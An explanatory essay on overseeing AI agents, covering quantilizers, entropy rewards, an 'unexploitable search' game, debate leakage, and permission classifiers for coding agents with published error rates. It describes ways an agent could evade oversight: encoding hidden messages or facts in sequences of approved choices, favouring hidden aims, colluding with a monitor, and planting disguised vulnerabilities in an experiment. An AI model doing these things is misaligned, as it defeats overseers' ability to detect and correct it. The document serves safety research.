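Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a year for a company, and 20 suppliers could fill each order equally well. If the agent chose at random, each supplier would get about 50 orders. Instead, it gives 100 to one favourite. Judged on its own, each order deserves approval and has a regret of zero. But the company may not want to depend so heavily on one supplier, and a rule for judging single orders can't take that into account. A reviewer who sees one order at a time would miss the pattern, but anyone who counted the year's orders would notice it, since chance would almost never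 give one supplier 100.

The choice can also carry a message. An agent that picks one of 1,024 equally good plans can convey 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Over 100 approvals, it can convey 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, and the overseer would see only 100 acceptable plans.

In *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute calls this the exploitable search problem. Its example is an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. The team focuses on low-stakes tasks, where no single failure is catastrophic and the damage comes from many small choices in the same direction.

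### A random draw from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 that an agent make its final choice at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of possible actions weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$.

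If a program draws at random from the passing plans, the agent's taste doesn't affect which of them the overseer gets. In the earlier example with ten plans and a bar of 0.72, this would raise the overseer's average from 0.77 to 0.83 when the agent's taste is opposed to the overseer's, as long as the agent couldn't hide any plans.

Taylor's main result limits how much harm the draw can do. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $P(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction contains a share $q$ of the base probability, so drawing from it divides the probability of each action there by $q$. Every action outside it gets zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) For every action, then, $P(a) \le p(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, it follows that

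$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

Drawing an action from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution causes at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of drawing from the whole distribution. If one base action in a million causes a serious accident, a draw from the top 1 percent causes one at most once in 10,000 times. The risk is that high only if all the dangerous actions rank in the top 1 percent. An agent that always took the highest-ranked action would cause an accident every time if a dangerous action ranked first.

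The derivation doesn't depend on how the actions were ranked, so the bound holds even if the ranking is wrong or comes from an agent with its own aims, provided the agent controls neither the base distribution nor the draw. For example, a developer could sample 1,000 plans from the base distribution, have the agent rank them, and let a separate program pick one of the top ten at random. A dangerous plan with base probability $p$ appears $1{,}000p$ times on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so the total chance of picking that plan is at most $100p$, as before.

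Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains why no other method can offer the same protection and score higher. If a method gives some action a probability above $p(a)/q$, and all the harm lies in that action, the method breaks the bound. A method that is safe against every possible pattern of harm must therefore keep each action's probability within this cap. It scores highest by filling the highest-ranked actions up to the cap, as a quantilizer does. Carey adds that penalising unusual actions is not enough on its own to give this protection. An agent that maximises its score minus a penalty tends to settle on one action, and if that action is harmful, the agent takes it every time.

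Quantilizing may also avoid a problem with satisficing. A satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximises, since this is an effective way to meet a threshold. As MIRI points out, a quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the people whose actions make up its base distribution almost never would.

### What the draw costs

The cap on the chance of picking a bad plan applies equally to good ones. Suppose one plan in a million is worth 1,000 and all the others are worth 1. An agent that picks at random from the top 1 percent will get the outstanding plan one time in 10,000, so the average value of its picks is about 1.1. If plan values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.995, almost as good as the best plan.

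A smaller $q$ raises the score but weakens the protection. If base actions do hidden harm $k$ on average, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is its average visible value minus $k/q$. The table uses the evenly spread plans and an invented $k$ of 0.0002.

| Fraction $q$ | Average visible value | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
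| 10% | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 2 | −1.00 |

The guarantee is best when $q$ is 2 percent. Beyond that, the agent gains very little visible value and risks much more hidden harm. But a developer who doesn't know $k$ can't find this point, and $k$ measures the harm that nobody has written into the objective.

In an online discussion between the AI safety researchers Wei Dai and Evan Hubinger, Hubinger suggested making the overseer's approval a constraint on training instead of something to maximise, and compared this to Dai's idea of using a quantilizer. Dai objected that a quantilizer would not find the best plans that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent could find, which would make it less competitive. He asked how conservative a quantilizer had to be to ensure safety, and how anyone could work out the trade-off.

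Hubinger answered that he had in mind a different training method, in which the model would learn to predict what an AI-assisted overseer would do, under the constraint that the overseer always found the model's workings acceptable. Its competitiveness would then depend mainly on how capable the assisted overseer was and how many resources the oversight required. Dai agreed that this was more promising, because an agent that learns its answers by imitation loses nothing when developers quantilize only the oversight. But he understood Christiano's programme to use reinforcement learning for the answers too, in which case the loss would remain. Hubinger said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. He also doubted the constraint he had suggested, partly because he wanted training to push the model strongly towards transparency. Neither of them proposed a value for $q$.

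### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. With a $q$ of 1 percent, it can make harmful actions up to 100 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. If 1 percent of base actions are harmful, the chance of harm could therefore be as high as 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Human behaviour is the usual candidate for the base distribution, on the theory that designers may forget to write down some kinds of failure but don't often commit those failures themselves. Carey's further conditions are that doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and that the agent doesn't make large, unnoticed benefits rarer. If ordinary actions have a small chance of enormous harm and an equal chance of enormous good, the two cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer might make the harm 100 times as likely without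 preserving the chance of good.

The base distribution must also stay the same when people start selecting from it. In the discussion under Carey's post, a commenter considered teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. A school could hire at random from the teachers who score above some threshold, and this works if teaching to the test is limited. If every teacher games the test as far as possible, the school no longer has a safe group to draw from. A base distribution made from an AI model's outputs would have the same problem if training had already taught the model to win approval.

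*Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Many draws in a row

The bound covers a single draw, but an agent may draw many times, for example when it places a thousand orders with a supplier. If each decision causes separate harm, the total still stays within $1/q$ times the base total. Harm that depends on a combination of decisions can grow much faster. Each draw from the top 1 percent can make its part of the combination 100 times as likely, so three draws can turn a one-in-a-million combination into a certainty.

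Taylor gives the example of a trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution makes both equally likely, so no choice can be more than twice as likely as in the base. But over a million minutes, the agent's choices could spell out any message a million bits long.

The remedy is to treat the whole sequence as one action and draw once. Any particular sequence is then at most 100 times as likely as before, however long it is, and a million-bit message remains practically impossible. However, the agent then gets only one round of selection for the entire sequence. Suppose it makes 1,000 independent decisions, each worth between 0 and 1. Drawing each decision separately from its top 1 percent averages 0.995 per decision, while drawing once from the top 1 percent of whole sequences averages about 0.52, barely above the base distribution's 0.50. This is a serious weakness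 when the danger comes from many small choices adding up. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Rewarding variety

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* instead proposes rewarding the agent for varying its choices. The post starts from an approval-directed agent that has many strategies its overseer would rate highly. Some may be bad in ways the overseer can't see, and nothing stops the agent from always choosing one of those.

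The proposal scores the agent's whole distribution over outputs, $d$, instead of a single output. If $f(y)$ is the overseer's rating of output $y$ and $b$ is a reference distribution, the agent maximises

$$\sum_y d(y)\,f(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y d(y)\,\log\frac{d(y)}{b(y)}.$$

The second term penalises the agent for straying from $b$ and for concentrating on a few outputs. The only optimum is $d(y) \propto b(y)\,e^{f(y)/\beta}$. The agent mostly imitates $b$ when $\beta$ is large and mostly favours high ratings when it is small. If 100 plans have the same rating and are equally likely under $b$, the optimum gives each the same probability. If five of them are bad despite their rating, the agent picks a bad one at most 5 percent of the time, whereas without the penalty it could do so every time.

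The penalty for ignoring this is small, though. An agent that always picks the same one of the 100 plans loses $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, that is less than 0.05, so an agent trained almost to the optimum could still pick a bad plan every time. The post acknowledges this problem, and also that there may be no value of $\beta$ both low enough for good work and high enough to prevent exploitation.

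A quantilizer is safer than the entropy method when a rating is badly wrong. Suppose a million ordinary plans have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one dangerous plan has a mistaken rating of 100,000. A draw from the top 1 percent picks the dangerous plan about one time in 10,000. The entropy method needs a $\beta$ of almost 11,000 to keep the dangerous plan's probability below even 1 percent. At that setting, a plan rated 100 is less than 1 percent more likely than a plan rated 0, so the ratings barely affect the choice among ordinary plans.

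Commenters also pointed out that developers can't easily measure the agent's entropy, or unpredictability, during training. They might train a second model to estimate how likely each output was, but if that model can't tell good plans from bad ones, it won't detect that the agent is producing only bad ones. The post's author suggested having the agent state a probability for each bit of its output before a program draws that bit, which makes the entropy easy to calculate. The author conceded that even a refined version would fail if the agent's output came from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

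The other problem would remain even with perfect measurement. Faulty plans may outnumber good ones, because a good plan may need every step to be right, while a plan with one subtle fault may leave the other steps free to vary. If 10 good plans and 990 faulty ones all look equally good, picking one at random, with equal odds for each, gives a faulty plan 99 percent of the time. The author agreed that designers would have to set up the problem so that giving each plan equal odds was desirable.

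### A game against predictable choices

*Unexploitable search* builds on this idea but criticises the use of entropy as a reward. Finding the true optimum is probably intractable, and an agent that falls short of it can add variety where it doesn't matter. For example, a coding agent adds about 33 bits of entropy by randomly choosing names for ten variables, with ten options for each, but only one bit by choosing fairly between two designs. It can therefore earn most of the reward while always using the same design.

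The team instead trains the agent through a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are again called Alice and Bob, but rather than debating, Alice does the task and Bob tries to spot a habit in how she does it.

1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
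4. If it does, Bob may look at her output and try to produce another that scores about as well and isn't evil under his rule. He wins if he succeeds, and otherwise Alice wins.

Bob's rule need not have anything to do with real evil. Suppose there are five equally good plans. Bob does best by labelling four of them evil and sparing one, because he can then offer the fifth as an alternative to any of the four. Alice wins only if she picks the one he spared. If she picks each plan a fifth of the time, she wins a fifth of the time whichever plan he spares. If she favours one plan, she must pick some other plan less than a fifth of the time, and Bob can spare that one.

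The team argues that the game has only one equilibrium if computing power is unlimited and outputs either score highly or don't. In that equilibrium, Alice is equally likely to choose any of the high-scoring outputs, and Bob spares each of them equally often. This prevents Alice from favouring any hidden aim, even though nobody has said what that aim might be.

To turn this into a statement about safety, the team assumes that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, such as the same program without its flaw. An even spread should then be good at least half the time, but this follows only if each bad output has its own good partner. If 99 flawed programs are all variants of the same sound one, an even spread over all 100 gives a flawed one 99 percent of the time. Commenters found the same problem in the entropy proposal.

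The ideal equilibrium is the same even spread that an entropy reward is meant to produce. The team hopes the game will reach something useful sooner, because developers can limit Bob to rules he can express in a short prompt. An output would count as evil if the prompt made a language model less likely to produce it. A short prompt can ask for a different experimental method, but no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by shuffling names. This works only if short prompts can distinguish everything that matters for safety. Bob must also try to win. If he shares a hidden aim with Alice, he could collude with her by leaving her habits alone.

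Alice also has to be able to choose at random, which language models do badly without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. An opponent fitted to a model's past choices could raise its own payoff by 16 to 56 percent, depending on the model. When the models could use a randomizer, the gain fell to between roughly zero and 14 percent. Training might make models better at this, but the results suggest that Alice should set the odds and have a program make the random draw.

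### Objections and a proposed test

A commenter objected that the game could make a good agent worse. If some of Bob's rules detect real harm, he can also use their opposites, which label every harmless output evil. If Alice always behaved well, she would lose whenever Bob reversed a rule and could offer a harmful output that scored as well as hers. She would have a reason to cause harm about half the time, and the commenter saw no way to bring that figure close to zero.

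One of the team replied that harmless solutions should usually far outnumber harmful ones, so the choices of an Alice who always behaves well are already spread almost evenly, and Bob would rarely gain from reversed rules. An Alice with a hidden aim would have to serve it on task after task while Bob's rules kept forcing her to spread her choices. The team member distinguished the modest goal of making her hidden aims hard to coordinate from the much stronger goal of making every kind of harm rare, and conceded that the stronger goal needs an assumption that probably doesn't hold for flaws in code.

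The same commenter thought the research example was really about withheld effort. If an overseer compares advice that mentions a problem with advice that doesn't, the overseer should prefer the first, provided they can recognise the problem. Debate can help them recognise it. The team answered that some problems are too hard to explain, and that an overseer may be able to judge each step without seeing how all the steps fit together.

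The commenter preferred to keep the agent close to what a person would do. A human would continue the agent's work from various points, a model would learn to imitate those continuations, and training would penalise the agent for departing from them. Like a quantilizer, this method treats human behaviour as a trusted base, and it directly discourages strange outputs rather than only spreading the agent's choices. The team replied that the method would hold a very capable agent to the human level and would need a steady supply of human work. The team member could imagine preferring it if capable people were cheap to consult.

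The team also described an experiment in which researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it on the game. If the rate of flawed code returned to its original level, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of flawed examples, the team would be fairly confident that the method was useful. This would show that the game can remove a planted habit, but an agent that varied its flaws while always serving the same end would be a harder test. The proposal came without experimental results, and no test of the game seems to have appeared since.

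### Choosing which true things to say

An agent has the same freedom to choose when it argues for a plan. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only true statements, while selecting evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which the debate wasn't about.

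Such choices can reveal more information when they are repeated. Suppose an agent must find one acceptable item in a long list, and each half of the list contains the same number of acceptable items. The agent knows whether some hidden claim is true. If it is true, the agent picks from the second half 60 percent of the time, and if it is false, the agent picks from the first half 60 percent of the time. Every answer is correct, and one answer reveals little. After 100 such searches, someone who knew this rule and checked which half the agent had picked from more often would correctly identify whether the claim was true about 98 percent of the time.

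Holland and colleagues prove a similar result for a formal version of debate. One debater works through a long computation and states a probability for each step, and the other can stop the debate and challenge one of these probabilities. The first debater can reveal a hidden fact by adding a tiny amount, $\Delta$, to every probability if the fact is true and subtracting it if the fact is false. As long as $\Delta$ is below a limit set by how sensitive the computation is to small errors, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what accurate probabilities would give. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until little about the fact remains unknown.

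These theorems don't measure how real debaters behave, and the leak they establish is slow. Even for the least sensitive computations they cover, $\Delta$ must be below 1/2,400, so $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. Debates in ordinary language are far shorter, but a debater who can choose which facts to mention can make much larger changes than a shift in the fourth decimal place.

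The paper addresses this by letting the second debater challenge a run of steps as well as a single one. A constant lean is easier to detect over a run because it adds up, while honest errors tend to cancel. Over a window of $W$ steps, the smallest lean that a challenge can expose shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{W}$, so a window of 100 steps can expose a lean one tenth as large as a single step can. A debater whose lean exceeds the new limit wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time.

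A company could check its agent's 1,000 orders in much the same way, by comparing each supplier's total with its expected share. It would have to know which suppliers were acceptable for each order and think to count suppliers rather than, say, delivery dates. The debate check has similar limits. The judge must re-examine every step in the window, and a lean that changes direction within the window can cancel out. Holland and colleagues therefore say only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps the hidden fact secret.

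## Comparing an action with doing nothing: permission checks and calibrated caution

Most overseers of working agents look at one pending action and either let it run or stop it, rather than comparing rival plans, judging debates or drawing plans at random. If they stop it, the default applies, which usually means nothing happens. So the overseer always knows one alternative, the default, even when the others are hidden.

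### What a permission check asks

Coding agents are a good example because their developers publish how the checks work. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

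Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but habit seems to matter too. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often later in a session.

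In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't need to review reading files or editing them inside the project, partly because version control can undo an edit. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier first flags anything doubtful in a fast pass, then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower one.

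The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and skipping review. By default, only the rule against leaking data is absolute. For the rest, the classifier checks whether the user asked for that exact action. According to Anthropic's documentation, asking Claude to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

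OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can approve an action because the risk is low or, according to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, because the user has sufficiently authorised a risky action.

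The two companies give these error rates in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| Checker | Test cases | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 17% |
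| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | | 0.7% |

The test cases differ too much to rank the two products. The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, and the 0.9 percent depends on counting every user approval as correct, which is doubtful if users approve out of habit. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

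In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. That is a mistake about permission, which these checks are meant to judge. They are not meant to judge whether the work is efficient. If an agent repairing a failing test runs a two-hour test suite ten times when once would be enough, then rewrites a whole module that needed a one-line change, every action passes because the agent destroys nothing, leaks nothing and stays inside the project.

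*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines an action as authorised if everything it explicitly targets, such as a job, a service or a branch of the code, is something the task allows the agent to modify. Authorisation therefore doesn't depend on how good the action is, so even a pointless change to a permitted branch is authorised.

Clearer rules make it easier to judge whether an action is permitted. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on synthetic tool calls labelled against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the share of violations that one model caught from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. A developer can write such examples because they describe the action itself, but nobody could write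 a similar list of the better actions an agent might have missed.

Users seem more demanding when they see a whole plan. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Plans are less routine than single commands, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But users see a plan before the work starts, when they can still ask for a different approach.

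### What happens after a denial

A denial can reveal a hidden alternative, much as a stricter merger rule can lead a firm to propose a better merger. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

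This is a limited way of finding better actions. The agent found another route only 4 times in 10,000 actions. Codex prompts the agent to look for a safer route, which may not be more useful. The companies also limit how often the agent can try again. Claude Code brings in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in its last fifty reviews.

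### Scoring an action against a safe one

A yes-or-no check doesn't show how far an action departs from the default, and someone has to set its strictness in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that scores the departure and adjusts its strictness as results come in.

The agent puts forward several candidate actions and gives each a score, $U(a)$, for how much it favours that action. One candidate is always a baseline, $a_0$, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then score every candidate. If $q_i(a)$ is overseer $i$'s score, the penalty for action $a$ is the total distance between its scores and the baseline's:

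$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. This is the agent's preferred action when $\lambda$ is zero and the baseline when $\lambda$ is large enough.

The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method for avoiding side effects that Turner and colleagues published in 2020. It penalises actions that greatly change how well an agent could pursue a set of other goals. For example, an agent that knocked down a wall to shorten its route would change its prospects for many unrelated goals. Calculating those prospects is hard outside simple simulations, so Overman and Bayati allow any numerical score instead, including a language model's rating of how suspicious code looks.

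The earlier four-plan example shows what the penalty can do. Plans A, B, C and D are worth 4, 7, 9 and −3 to the overseer, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose a single overseer scores only safety, from 0 to 10.

| Option | Agent's score ($U$) | Safety score | Penalty | Net score, $\lambda = 0$ | Net score, $\lambda = 1$ | Net score, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
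| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | **8** | −1 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −8 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 8 | **10** | 2 | −70 |

A moderate $\lambda$ replaces the harmful plan D with A, and a very high one replaces A with doing nothing. No value of $\lambda$ selects B or C. All three harmless plans have the same penalty, so the agent chooses among them by its own preference and regret stays at 5. The overseer saw all the candidates this time, so the whole loss comes from wrong selection.

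The results would be worse if the overseer scored each plan's full value. The penalty counts distance from doing nothing in either direction, so C, the best plan, would get a penalty of 9 for being so much better than doing nothing, while D would get only 3. The system would choose D until $\lambda$ reached 3⅓ and do nothing after that. The overseer therefore has to score how worrying an action is rather than how good it is.

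### Calibrating the caution

The right $\lambda$ depends on how reliable the overseers are and how often the agent proposes something harmful, and a developer rarely knows either. Overman and Bayati take their solution from conformal decision theory, a method for tuning a decision rule according to the mistakes it makes. The developer chooses a target rate of harm, $\alpha$. After each action the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates

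$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With a 5 percent target and an $\eta$ of 0.3, each harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which is exactly a 5 percent rate of harm.

Let $\bar\lambda$ be a level of caution at which the system always takes the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that after steps 0 to $t$, the average loss is at most

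$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

The proof shows that $\lambda$ can never rise above $\bar\lambda + \eta$, because once it reaches $\bar\lambda$, the system takes the baseline, no harm follows and $\lambda$ falls again. Since $\lambda$ is a running total of past losses minus the allowance of $\alpha$ per step, this bound limits total losses.

The result holds whatever situations arise, even if an adversary picks them. But it can take many actions to become useful. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the target is 5 percent, the rate is guaranteed to be at most 8.7 percent after 300 actions and 5.4 percent after 3,000.

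The method does need the baseline to be harmless in every situation. The overseers must also score every other candidate at least slightly differently from the baseline, because a candidate at zero distance gets no penalty, however cautious the system is. The system must also find out whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in finding out does little damage, and that random errors in the feedback matter less over time. The effect of a consistent error doesn't fade, so if a checker missed half of all flawed code, a system with a target of 5 percent flawed code could let through about 10 percent.

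The guarantee also covers only the average violation rate. A 5 percent target allows about 50 violations in 1,000 actions, which might be tolerable for untidy code but not for deleted databases. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### Tests with a sabotaged patch

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch took 9 to 12 turns, and half the time the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a vulnerability in it. The other two took less work, and Sonnet always wrote them honestly. The smallest served as the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it, the problem and four random files from the project.

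| Rule | Sabotaged patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but solved far fewer problems as a result. Picking patches at random, with a 9 percent chance of the most thorough patch and the smallest patch otherwise, would also produce about 5 percent sabotaged patches and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. With the ten overseers, the method solved only two or three more problems out of 300. The overseers evidently had trouble telling sabotaged patches from honest ones, which isn't surprising, since they saw so little of the code and the vulnerabilities were designed to look like ordinary programming choices.

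The lottery, however, works only if someone already knows how often the thorough patches are sabotaged, whereas the calibrated method can set its level of caution without that information. When the researchers raised the rate of sabotage from 20 to 80 percent partway through, the calibrated method chose sabotaged patches 6.1 percent of the time during that phase, against a target of 5 percent. The rate rose to 18.2 percent under a rival method, in which the overseers voted and the system adjusted the pass mark.

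Overman and Bayati also used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. These games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5 percent and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a 15 percent target, the rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward was slightly higher, at 55.5. With a 5 percent target, the rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward fell to 39.5, compared with 35.0 for always taking the baseline action.

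### When the agent decides whether to ask

Permission checks and calibrated caution both apply whether or not the agent cooperates. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step whether to act on its own ("play") or defer to a human ("ask"). The human simultaneously chooses whether to let things run ("trust") or pay attention ("oversee"). The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

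Their main result gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting alone doesn't harm the human. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that one shared function, $\Phi$, tracks both players' incentives. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_H$ are the agent's and the human's ways of choosing, their long-run values are

$$V_A = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + W_A(\pi_H) \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_H = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + W_H(\pi_A).$$

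Each player's private term, $W$, depends only on what the other player does. The human's term, $W_H$, also must not fall when the agent stops asking in some situation, so the human can't have a separate reason to enjoy being asked.

Suppose the agent would gain 3 by acting alone. The change can't affect $W_A$, so $\Phi$ must rise by 3. The human gets the same 3 from $\Phi$ and loses nothing through $W_H$, so the human gains at least 3.

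The result depends mostly on its conditions, which assume that the two players' interests already move together. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, and the conclusion then follows immediately. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large amount for an unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. If some pair of strategies is completely safe, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the total penalty further by safely changing strategy alone.

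If each player also has private rewards of up to $\kappa$ per step, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, that is $400\kappa$, so the human's guarantee can be weak even when private rewards are small.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained an agent to cross a small grid and then added lava to its usual route. The overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent and overseer learned to avoid the lava completely, using oversight on about 28 percent of steps. In the second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human in 144 scenarios with tools such as email and smart locks. After training, the agent asked 99.4 percent of the time at risky points and 3.9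 percent of the time at safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8 percent of the time at risky points and 2.7 percent of the time at safe ones.

The players learned to coordinate without exchanging messages, which is encouraging, but the researchers chose the risky points in advance and built the penalties into the training. A real agent would have to recognise the risk itself. No people took part, and the study of permission requests suggests that a person wouldn't stay as attentive as the model did.

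The shared reward also does not depend on how good a safe action is. Plans A and C would earn the same reward, so training on it would give an agent no incentive to find out which plan the human preferred.

### What one visible alternative tells the overseer

If an overseer can estimate the value of an action and of doing nothing, it can approve only actions that are at least as good as nothing. In the four-plan example, A is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0, so approving A is clearly right if those are the only choices. Writing $a_0$ for doing nothing, the most that any plan could have added splits into two parts:

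$$\max_x v(x) - v(a_0) = \big[v(a) - v(a_0)\big] + \big[\max_x v(x) - v(a)\big].$$

The best plan gains 9 over doing nothing. Plan A gains 4, so its regret is 5. The overseer can estimate the gain of 4 by comparing A with doing nothing, but that comparison reveals nothing about A's regret. A's gain would still be 4 if A were the best plan or if another plan were worth 1,000.

Comparing a bad plan with the default does give the overseer a useful minimum for regret. Plan D is worth −3, so approving it means a regret of at least 3, whatever the other options are. For any plan that beats the default, that minimum is zero, which the overseer already knew.

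An action can pass a permission check and still be worse than doing nothing, because the check tests for serious harm and missing consent, not for benefit. The ten runs of the test suite used time and money and achieved no more than one run would have. Nine of them were worse than doing nothing, but permitting them was still correct. The loss from one such action is small, but losses can add up when an agent takes thousands of them.

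The value of doing nothing can also change during a task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. If it never starts, the value is 0. If it stops halfway, the records are unusable and the value is −10. If it finishes, the new system is slightly worse than the old one, and the value is −2. Halfway through, finishing is better than stopping by 8, so the overseer should let the agent finish if the move can't be undone. But an overseer who reviews the whole plan before the agent starts can compare −2 with 0 and refuse. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent can't make edits until the user approves a plan.

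### When doing nothing does harm

Blocking a coding agent's action usually causes only a short delay. Anthropic says a wrongly blocked action leads to one retry, since the agent is told why and can look for another way. But if the agent keeps getting denials and no user is present, Claude Code ends the process. If the job was to renew a security certificate before midnight, the website may then go down. Rates of wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions count every mistake equally, so they don't show how much harm a block like this does.

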